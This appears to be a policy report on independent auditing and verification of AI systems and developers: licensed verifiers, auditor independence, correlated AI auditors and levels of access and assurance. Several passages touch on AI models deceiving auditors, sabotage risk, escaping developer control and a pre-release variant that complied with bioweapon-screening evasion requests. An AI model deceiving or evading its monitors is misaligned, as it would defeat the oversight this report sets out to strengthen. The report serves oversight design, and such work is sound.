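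If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The verifier cannot stop the model itself, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict it. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable danger that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must arise in one of several ways, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

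Supporters argue that competition will produce better tests than a single agency could. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says that simply paying CAISI to run the tests would not work because "the tests don't exist yet". The Foundation for American Innovation expects the market to attract former engineers from AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that the bill doesn't fix one testing method in law.

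Because the developer chooses its verifier, verifiers may compete by being lenient. To discourage this, the bill requires the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, so it has a strong reason to report what it finds.

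But it may take years for anyone to notice a lenient verifier, because disasters are rare. If a verifier has approved ten models and no disaster has followed, that record is still consistent with a 26% chance of disaster per approval, by the earlier formula for clean samples. The Commerce Department would have to judge verifiers by the quality of their work, for instance by ordering a second verifier to repeat some assessments, which the bill allows.

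The bill's standard is also very broad. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass deaths, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. How verifiers apply the standard will therefore depend largely on regulations the department has yet to write.

The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms might take on the work without that protection, but it removes one of the usual penalties for carelessness.

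Industry groups worry instead about developers' trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said an earlier draft of the bill could put these at risk, the Washington Examiner reported. The introduced bill partly addresses this by letting developers impose narrow confidentiality rules and remove secrets from the published report.

No government has yet licensed verifiers for the most capable models, but the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of independent verification, due by November 2026. If the study recommended such a system, it was also to examine licensing.

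### An industry body under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees US stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, July 2026) proposes a similar body for advanced AI, with a board that would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

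The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking ability, biological danger and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The body would also develop tests that companies had never seen, so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

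Industry funding makes this proposal attractive because testing needs expensive computers and experts whom governments struggle to hire. The plan has also made early political progress. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI support broadly similar arrangements, according to Axios, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Hassabis also wants the body to have the power to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Government supervision could be an advantage here, because competitors who agreed to slow down on their own might break antitrust law.

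The SEC would oversee the new body, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. That makes it a convenient choice legally, but its expertise is in securities, and it would need people who could judge the quality of the body's tests.

Nguyen and colleagues compare the new body's funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by having more public governors than industry governors, but public governors can develop their own conflicts of interest and gradually stop putting the public first. The new body would also be a prime target for spies because it would have early access to every leading developer's models.

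The three authors still think the idea could work if its designers split it up. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, so they could not quietly withdraw either.

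This addresses the problem of influence well, although the result would no longer be much like FINRA. It also fills a gap in the original proposal, which concentrates on models nearing release. A company could use a dangerous model internally for months before the 30 days began. Nguyen and colleagues would extend access to such models, and would certify a company's continuing processes instead of a single test result that the next update could make obsolete.

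### A standing board funded through a trust

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. One of the board's founding members describes it in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) and recommends it as a starting point for AI. The board has 21 members from around the world. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. Meta is the only contributor to the independent trust that funds the board.

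The board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta. When the company removed a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, the board overturned the decision and Meta restored the video. The board's wider recommendations are not binding, but a committee tracks whether Meta follows them and publishes the results.

A board of this kind can consider questions that a technical test cannot settle, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss a political protest. It can also criticise the company in public, as the founding member did when Meta cut back its moderation.

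Meta's Oversight Board has the same limit as the tribunal in Robodebt, which could correct individual cases but not the formula behind them. The board has an advantage over the tribunal because it publishes its decisions, but Meta can still decline to change the policy behind a mistake. The board also acts mostly after the harm has happened, which the founding member considers too slow for AI. The article therefore recommends boards that are funded by the whole industry and can investigate emerging risks before they spread.

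Those changes would help, but a developer probably would not give such a board power over expensive decisions. Restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a new model could cost a developer billions of dollars. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when competitors did not make the same commitment, and a board that could order a pause would likewise leave the company bound to pause when its competitors were not.

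### Which body suits which system

The *benefits office* needs a public auditor with a legal right to its files, who answers to the legislature and not to the ministry that promised the savings. This auditor would be most like the government institutes, but with compulsory access. The office's errors are frequent and fairly easy to recognise, so the auditor needs experienced caseworkers more than AI researchers. At fifteen minutes each, deciding 250 approved cases again would take about 63 hours.

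New York's experience supports this choice, because the State Comptroller found many potential violations that the city's own department had missed. But the Ombudsman's review of Robodebt failed despite its independence, so the auditor must read the claimants' documents directly instead of accepting the office's account of them. An internal team could run the planted-error tests between audits, but the auditor should choose the errors. The software company's self-assessment is not enough, because the company cannot know how carefully the six overseers read.

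A hospital that uses an AI system to spot possible strokes on brain scans needs both a certifier and an internal review team. The certifier, normally a notified body in the EU, can examine the product once for every hospital that buys it, with access to data that no single hospital could obtain, and can keep a dangerous product off the market. But the system may do worse with a particular hospital's older scanners or different mix of patients, and only that hospital can easily compare the system's alerts with the patients' final diagnoses.

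The US bank guidance takes the same approach to software that banks buy. Even if the seller withholds the code, the bank should keep checking how well the product performs. The doctors and statisticians who check the hospital's system should be able to have it switched off. A hospital run by a US federal agency would already need an independent review because, according to Mondaq, the federal memo presumes that AI affecting diagnosis or treatment is high-impact. A standing board would suit the hospital badly because a patient whose stroke was missed cannot wait for an appeal.

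A *company building the most capable models* needs oversight from a licensed verifier, a government institute and a public official who can stop a model. These models change constantly and can be dangerous before release, so the reviewer needs continuing access to how the company uses them internally, which the FRONTIER Act would provide. The institute should test for dangers that involve state secrets. The public official should hold the power to stop a model because that decision could cost a company billions of dollars or expose the public to a disaster, and a private firm paid by the developer is poorly suited to make it. An industry body could usefully fund shared tests, but it should not make the final decisions about its own members.

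Congress has not passed the bill, so for now these companies will hire their own auditors under the White House Accord. They could make those audits much more credible by copying two of the bill's rules into the contracts. The rules would require each auditor to send its report to CAISI and the company at the same time, and to state in the report what the company had not let it see.

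## Keeping the reviewer independent

Each company that signed the White House Accord chooses its own auditor, pays it, tells it what to examine and can hire a different one next year. These powers give the auditor reasons to go easy on the company, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

### How an auditor comes to depend on its client

A company that can choose its auditor will tend to avoid firms known for harsh reports, and audit firms know this. A firm can even estimate what harshness would cost it:

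*cost of a critical report = increase in the chance of losing the client × future fees from that client*

Suppose an audit firm charges an AI developer $500,000 a year and hopes to keep the work for five more years, so that $2.5 million in future fees is at stake. If a critical report makes the firm 40 percentage points more likely to lose the client, the report costs it $1 million on average, or twice what it earned from the audit. (These figures are invented.)

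The people who brief an auditor can mislead even an honest one. The Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt did not depend on the departments for his pay, but he relied on them for documents and for their account of the law.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public rarely sees the terms on which AI developers give outsiders access to confidential information, and that developers can strongly influence what a reviewer publishes.

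Documents on AI audits often don't make clear who the auditor should be. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) examined 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. The developers of the audited system had a significant role in 46.6% of them. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor", and most of those did not give the auditor's position or qualifications. Developers often have to take part because they know how the data reach the model, but someone else should decide what counts as a failure. Many of these documents do not specify who decides.

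### The Gujarat pollution-audit trial

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's environmental regulator has relied on private auditors, who measure a plant's air and water pollution three times a year and then file a report. The plants chose and paid these auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, lists four changes:

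- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. It rechecked about 20% of the audits.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

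Auditors under the old system typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the rechecks showed that about 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is modest compared with the normal differences between plants, but still impressive because the trial changed only the audits, not the pollution limits. The regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

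The plants got all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment, for example, might get a much smaller effect.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that hires its own auditor has the same power over that auditor as a Gujarat factory had over the one it hired, so the incentives are very similar. New York's audits of automated hiring tools are the closest match because they cover many employers, and the auditor reports a number that someone else could recalculate from the same records. The city could assign auditors at random and recheck a fifth of their reports without any new technology.

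Audits of the most capable AI models are harder to verify than audits of factory emissions, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its users. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two honest auditors of an AI model could reach different conclusions, so a disagreement on a recheck would be weaker evidence of cheating than it is for emissions.

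Random rechecks also work best on auditors with many clients. If an agency rechecks a fifth of all reports, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while one who falsifies two has only a 36% chance. Very few companies build the most capable models, so their auditors have few clients, and a supervisor should recheck part of every audit.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. When an auditor in Gujarat accurately reported that a plant exceeded a legal limit, the regulator could penalise the plant. An AI developer that receives a bad report may face no such penalty.

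### Assignment, pooled fees and rotation

A third party could draw each developer's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, after removing any with a conflict of interest. This removes the auditor's reward for being lenient, but the auditor may know less about the developer's kind of system, and the developer must show its secrets to a firm it did not pick. One solution is to let the developer object for specific reasons, such as the firm's work for a competitor, and to publish the number of objections. Whoever keeps the list also gains power, and after the defence department's treatment of Anthropic, developers would probably not want the list kept by an official who also buys AI for the government.

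With *pooled fees*, every developer pays into a common fund and the fund pays the auditors. An auditor then loses no income by upsetting one developer. But someone has to set the fee, and an auditor on a fixed fee earns more per hour by doing less work. Gujarat used rechecks and bonuses to counter this incentive. Brundage and colleagues want people to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors, so that auditors depend less on the companies they audit.

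*Rotation* means changing the auditor after a set period. If the firm in the invented example had a single three-year contract that the developer could neither end early nor renew, it would not lose future audit fees by writing a critical report. But each change of auditor loses knowledge of the developer's systems. A new team that needed six months to learn them would spend a sixth of its term doing so.

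US law requires the partner who leads the audit of a listed company to step aside after five years, but the audit firm can stay. This is a weaker safeguard than changing the firm, because a new partner takes a fresh look at the accounts but the firm still has fees to lose if it displeases the company.

### Jobs, other income and the right to publish

A *cooling-off period* stops people from moving straight between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in both directions, because an auditor may be hoping for a job at the developer, and a former employee of the developer may end up judging their own work. The same problem can arise between auditors and the body that supervises them. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which audits its supervisor planned to inspect.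 Former staff of the supervisor who had joined KPMG helped it get this information.

Cooling-off periods have a bigger downside in AI than in accounting because so few people understand the most capable models. A two-year ban would keep some of the best candidates out of auditing altogether, especially if developers pay much more. A shorter ban, combined with a permanent rule against reviewing one's own past work, might be a sensible compromise.

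Auditors can also disclose their other income from a client. This is easy and clearly worth doing, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron disclosed both figures to its shareholders months before it collapsed in an accounting scandal. Limiting or banning other work would have been a stronger safeguard. In AI, disclosure should include free computing time, early access to models, and shares in the developer.

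The *right to publish* lets an auditor release its findings without the company's approval. Some reviewers already publish their own reports. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with one layer of safeguards switched off, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then provided an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio published its account of the episode on 2 December, about two weeks after the model's release.

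That is a good example of a reviewer reporting an unwelcome finding and a developer acting on it, but we cannot infer from it how often contracts prevent other reviewers from publishing the problems they find. A right to publish also has dangers, since a detailed report on a biological weakness could help an attacker. The contract could give the developer a fixed time to point out secrets and dangerous details, and have a neutral person decide any dispute so that the developer cannot remove criticism by calling it confidential.

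### Accreditation and a supervisor of auditors

*Accreditation* means that a recognised body confirms an auditor's competence and independence. Lawmakers may require audits before anyone has worked out what should qualify someone as an auditor. Illinois's AI safety law, for example, requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026). Strict entry requirements could worsen the shortage of auditors, but lax ones would let almost anybody sell a certificate.

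The main international standard in this area is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets requirements, including impartiality, for bodies that certify an organisation's *AI management system*, meaning its policies and procedures for handling AI. But certifying these procedures does not establish that a particular model is safe, and the client normally still chooses and pays the certifier.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has written a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. When evaluators all insist on the same terms, a developer finds it harder to play one against another. The standard is voluntary, though, so a developer can look for an evaluator that has not adopted it.

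Somebody has to check whether accredited auditors keep doing good work. For financial audits of listed US companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this. Congress created it in 2002 after Enron's collapse. According to the PCAOB's *Furthering Our Special Relationship*, the board's main tasks are to register audit firms, set standards and evaluate whether auditors meet them. Only registered firms may play a substantial part in these audits. The law that created the board also strengthened companies' audit committees. These groups of directors now hire the auditor, a job previously done by the managers whose accounts the auditor checks.

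Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI auditors. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they may gain from a larger market for audits, but the body would also supervise them.

The PCAOB's example is only partly encouraging, because audited companies still pay their auditors. *Accounting's Big Lie*, from POGO, a group that investigates government failures, quotes the accounting scholar J. Edward Ketz, who called this "a patronage system that rewards cozy relationships between auditors and clients". Independence rules can also weaken over time. *Auditor independence*, from the critical newsletter The Dig, describes a renewed push at the Securities and Exchange Commission to relax them. A supervisor is therefore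 useful, but reviewers still need to be paid and assigned independently of the companies they review.

### What auditors say about the White House Accord

Some of the sharpest criticism of the accord comes from people who would like to do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent checks on assessment quality.

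Desai discloses in her article that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Rules that require accreditation would bring her company business and keep out some cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, is open about this interest. It argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut.

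The auditors' complaint is still correct, and critics who don't sell audits have reached similar conclusions. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. The auditors' commercial interest matters more for the remedy. Accreditation suits established firms, while random assignment and pooled fees would stop them from competing for clients, and Desai's article does not propose either.

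### When an AI system is the reviewer

Auditors increasingly use AI systems to do part of their work, which creates a non-financial kind of dependence. If the auditor's AI is built on the same model as the system it checks, the two are likely to make the same mistakes. If the benefits system again counted a one-off bonus as regular pay, even an independent public auditor using a tool built on the same model might well repeat the error and confirm the recommendation.

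Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula to show how much this matters:

*chance that both miss a fault = p_A·p_B + ρ·√(p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B))*

Here *p_A* is the chance that the audited system misses the fault, and *p_B* is the chance that the auditor's system does. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely their misses coincide. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two systems always miss exactly the same faults.

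Suppose each misses 20% of faults, so *p_A* and *p_B* are both 0.2. The first part of the formula is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the square root is 0.16.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Chance that both miss a fault | Of the 20 faults in 100 that the audited system misses, the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

The auditor's system is equally accurate in all three rows, so its accuracy when tested alone does not show how useful it will be as a check on another system.

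Adding more AI auditors of the same kind helps less than their number suggests. A formula from survey statistics treats *n* auditors with correlation *ρ* as equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges rated AI-written text, so the correlation in real audits could be higher or lower.

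People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs were hard. So a human reviewer is not perfectly independent of an AI system either, but does not inherit its model's errors.

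### Grading independence in three parts

Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to stop describing themselves as simply "independent" and to report three grades from 0 to 3. One is for who controls the auditor, another for what technology the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and the last for how hard the evidence is to falsify. (The next section deals with the integrity of logs.)

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
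|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and safeguards | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same managers | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records that reveal later changes |
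| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared trained components, plus fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware that proves which software ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator-appointed auditor would get a 0 if it used the audited company's own model and accepted the system's description of itself. If a company will not disclose which model its system uses, the grade for shared technology cannot exceed 1. A named person must always sign the final opinion.

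By this measure, ISO/IEC 42006 covers only control of the auditor, not shared technology or the integrity of evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander also give grade 3 for control to the notified bodies that certify products under EU law. That seems too generous, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body, an arrangement that fits their own description of grade 2.

They then used a model to calculate how well different arrangements would work. An internal audit team using an AI agent from the same model family, with ordinary provider logs, would find and report only 5.9% of the missed faults in two of the four categories and would find none in the other two. An outside firm with the same model family but better records would do little better on most faults, at 8.9%. An internal team with different technology and the best records would reach at least 51.6% in every category.

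These percentages depend on assumptions and don't measure real audits. The 5.9% figure is based on the assumptions that 90% of the AI auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the audited system, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied these two assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros depend instead on the assumption that some faults leave no trace in logs that the provider or operator can alter. The ranking of the arrangements held under moderate changes to the assumptions, but halving the differences between the grades for shared technology changed it.

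The Gujarat trial gives reason to doubt the model's assumption that a client-paid firm reports 90% of the faults it finds, while an auditor appointed by a third party reports all of them. Under that assumption, switching to the third-party auditor raises the lowest detection rate only from 77% to 86%. But Gujarat's client-paid auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particles when 59% were, which is about 12% of the true number. If the model used 12% instead of 90%, the client-paid firm's detection rate would fall from 77% to about 10%. The comparison is rough, and AI auditors may well be more honest, but it suggests that who pays the auditor could matter far more than the model implies.

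### Whether models can judge safety research

Even a model from a different supplier may lack the judgement that a review needs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Ten experienced AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one was clearly better.

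The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the test is weak evidence of which model is best. But nearly all the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

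Part of the problem was that the models responded to things that should not have mattered. Baig and colleagues show in the full paper that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it.

The test has weaknesses as a measure of judgement. The answer counted as right is a researcher's opinion, and researchers could discuss their answers and change their minds, which the models could not do. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

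Judging a research proposal is also different from finding a fault. AI reviewers can be very good at narrow tasks with a known right answer. For example, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. But the *TASTE* results are a warning against letting AI reviewers decide which risks deserve investigation or whether a developer's safety argument is convincing.

The benefits office's auditor could therefore use an AI tool from another supplier to look for unusual patterns in the month's records, but its own caseworkers should still decide the 250 sampled cases without seeing the tool's output.

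## What the reviewer must see, and how a review is carried out

Even an independent reviewer can reach a wrong conclusion by accepting an incomplete log or testing a version of the system that nobody uses. A reviewer first settles the scope and criteria, then gets access, gathers evidence and runs tests. After the organisation has had a chance to correct factual errors, the reviewer writes a conclusion, publishes it and states when it expires.

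### Deciding what the conclusion will cover

The scope is the list of systems, risks and dates that a review covers. Reviewers often examine one part of an organisation and then draw a conclusion about all of it, which Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*. They describe four ways to make this error at an AI developer:

- The reviewer examines the best-known product and misses an internal model with wider permissions.
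- The reviewer tests a system whose filters or tools differ from those that customers use.
- Each part is safe separately, but the parts are dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside an agent that chains many actions together.
- The public product is secure, but the model's weights are easy to steal, and a thief could run them without any safeguards.

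Most existing checks can lead to this error. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Aviation auditors test for a fault at the level where it arises. Davis and colleagues give the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as an example of what happens when such testing fails. No one had adequately reviewed the updated control software or trained the pilots to counter its errors.

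At the benefits office, a test that finds the model right 97% of the time does not measure whether the six overseers catch the errors in the other 3%. A review can have a narrow scope if its conclusion is equally narrow, but the reviewer should be free to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up.

### Choosing the criteria

A criterion, like an enforceable rule, must be specific enough that a system can fail it. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, say that a claim about a system's robustness must identify the system, the conditions and the acceptable result. One example is "The system reads the monthly income correctly from at least 98% of payslips photographed with a phone", although a pass would not show that the system can read handwritten payslips. Brundage and colleagues also recommend writing down the questions,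 measures and pass marks before seeing any results.

The criteria for reviewing companies that build the most capable models may come from the companies' own safety frameworks. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* examines reviews by outside parties of whether a company follows its framework. For instance, if a company had promised in its framework to run a security test before every release, the reviewer would compare the test and release dates and ask who approved the release.

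The paper argues that such reviews can make companies more likely to comply and can reassure both directors and outsiders. It also accepts that they can create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation, and suggests using practices from other industries to reduce these problems. A company must decide who does the review, what information the reviewer may use, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, how the findings affect development and release, and when to hold the review. For each decision, the paper offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. The minimalist approach makes it easy to start, but a company could stay with it for years and still advertise that it had an outside review.

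A company can also follow a weak framework perfectly, so reviewers should judge the risk as well as the compliance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, did both in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Reporting only one of these findings would have misled readers.

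### What each kind of access reveals

A reviewer with *black-box access* can only query a system and look at its outputs. This is enough to find many faults. For example, a reviewer could submit invented claims to the benefits system and discover that it counts a one-off bonus as regular pay.

*Grey-box access* lets a reviewer see some of the system's inner workings, such as intermediate results and samples of logs. Suppose the system replaces any payslip it cannot read with the average income for the claimant's occupation. Many of the resulting recommendations would be right by luck, and a black-box tester would probably see nothing wrong. A reviewer who could see the income figure behind each recommendation would notice the substitution.

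*White-box access* lets the reviewer inspect the weights, the code and the training. Suppose the code contains a stricter rule that takes effect at the start of the next financial year. Until then the rule leaves no trace in the outputs or the logs, but someone who reads the code can find it. (Weights are much harder to read than code, so white-box access does not make a trained model's behaviour equally clear.)

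Other faults lie outside the software. For example, a manager may have told the overseers to clear 80 cases a day, which a reviewer would learn only from staff or internal emails. Owotogbe and colleagues use the term *outside-the-box access* for access to information about how an organisation develops and deploys a system, such as documentation and internal test results. Reviewers can also interview staff to learn what nobody wrote down.

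METR found a discrepancy of this kind at Anthropic. In August 2026, the company's public risk report stated that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two and a higher figure was considered plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Testing the model could not have shown that the public wording was firmer than the private wording.

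Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse.

### Four levels of assurance

An *assurance level* is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels for audits of the most advanced AI developers.

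| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, concealment | Achievable already |
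| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, plus safety documents, records of incidents and staff interviews | Negligence, selective use of favourable tests, breaches of policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box for all models, plus any person, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
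| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody yet knows | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

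The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

In practice, several of METR's reviews of Anthropic have dealt mainly with documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR published a review based on an unredacted report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on a single internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". These reviews examined documents in more depth than level 1 requires but involved less testing, so they don't fit the scale neatly.

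METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. The duration, documents and interviews all fit level 2.

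But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. The assessment also dealt with one question, how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and not with the safety of the company as a whole. It is therefore fair to call it a partial level 2 review, which arrived a few months later than Brundage and colleagues had expected level 2 to become feasible. No published review of an AI developer appears to have come close to level 3. (Three of the contributors to the scale work at METR, so it would be better if someone else graded METR's reviews.)

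### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have serious reasons for limiting access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible without revealing secrets. Giving more people access to a model's weights also creates more opportunities for theft.

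Brundage and colleagues accept these concerns and propose ways to manage them. Reviewers can work at the company's offices or on devices that the company monitors, and can divide the material so that nobody sees all of it. Companies planning a merger already use *clean teams*, whose members may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

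A secure test environment can keep reviewers from copying the model and keep the company from watching the tests and training its next model to pass them. As of early 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tried this on protected hardware, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. For a developer at the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.02% of revenue. The same expense could ruin a small company that sells software to benefits offices, so a public auditor would have to do most audits of such companies at public expense.

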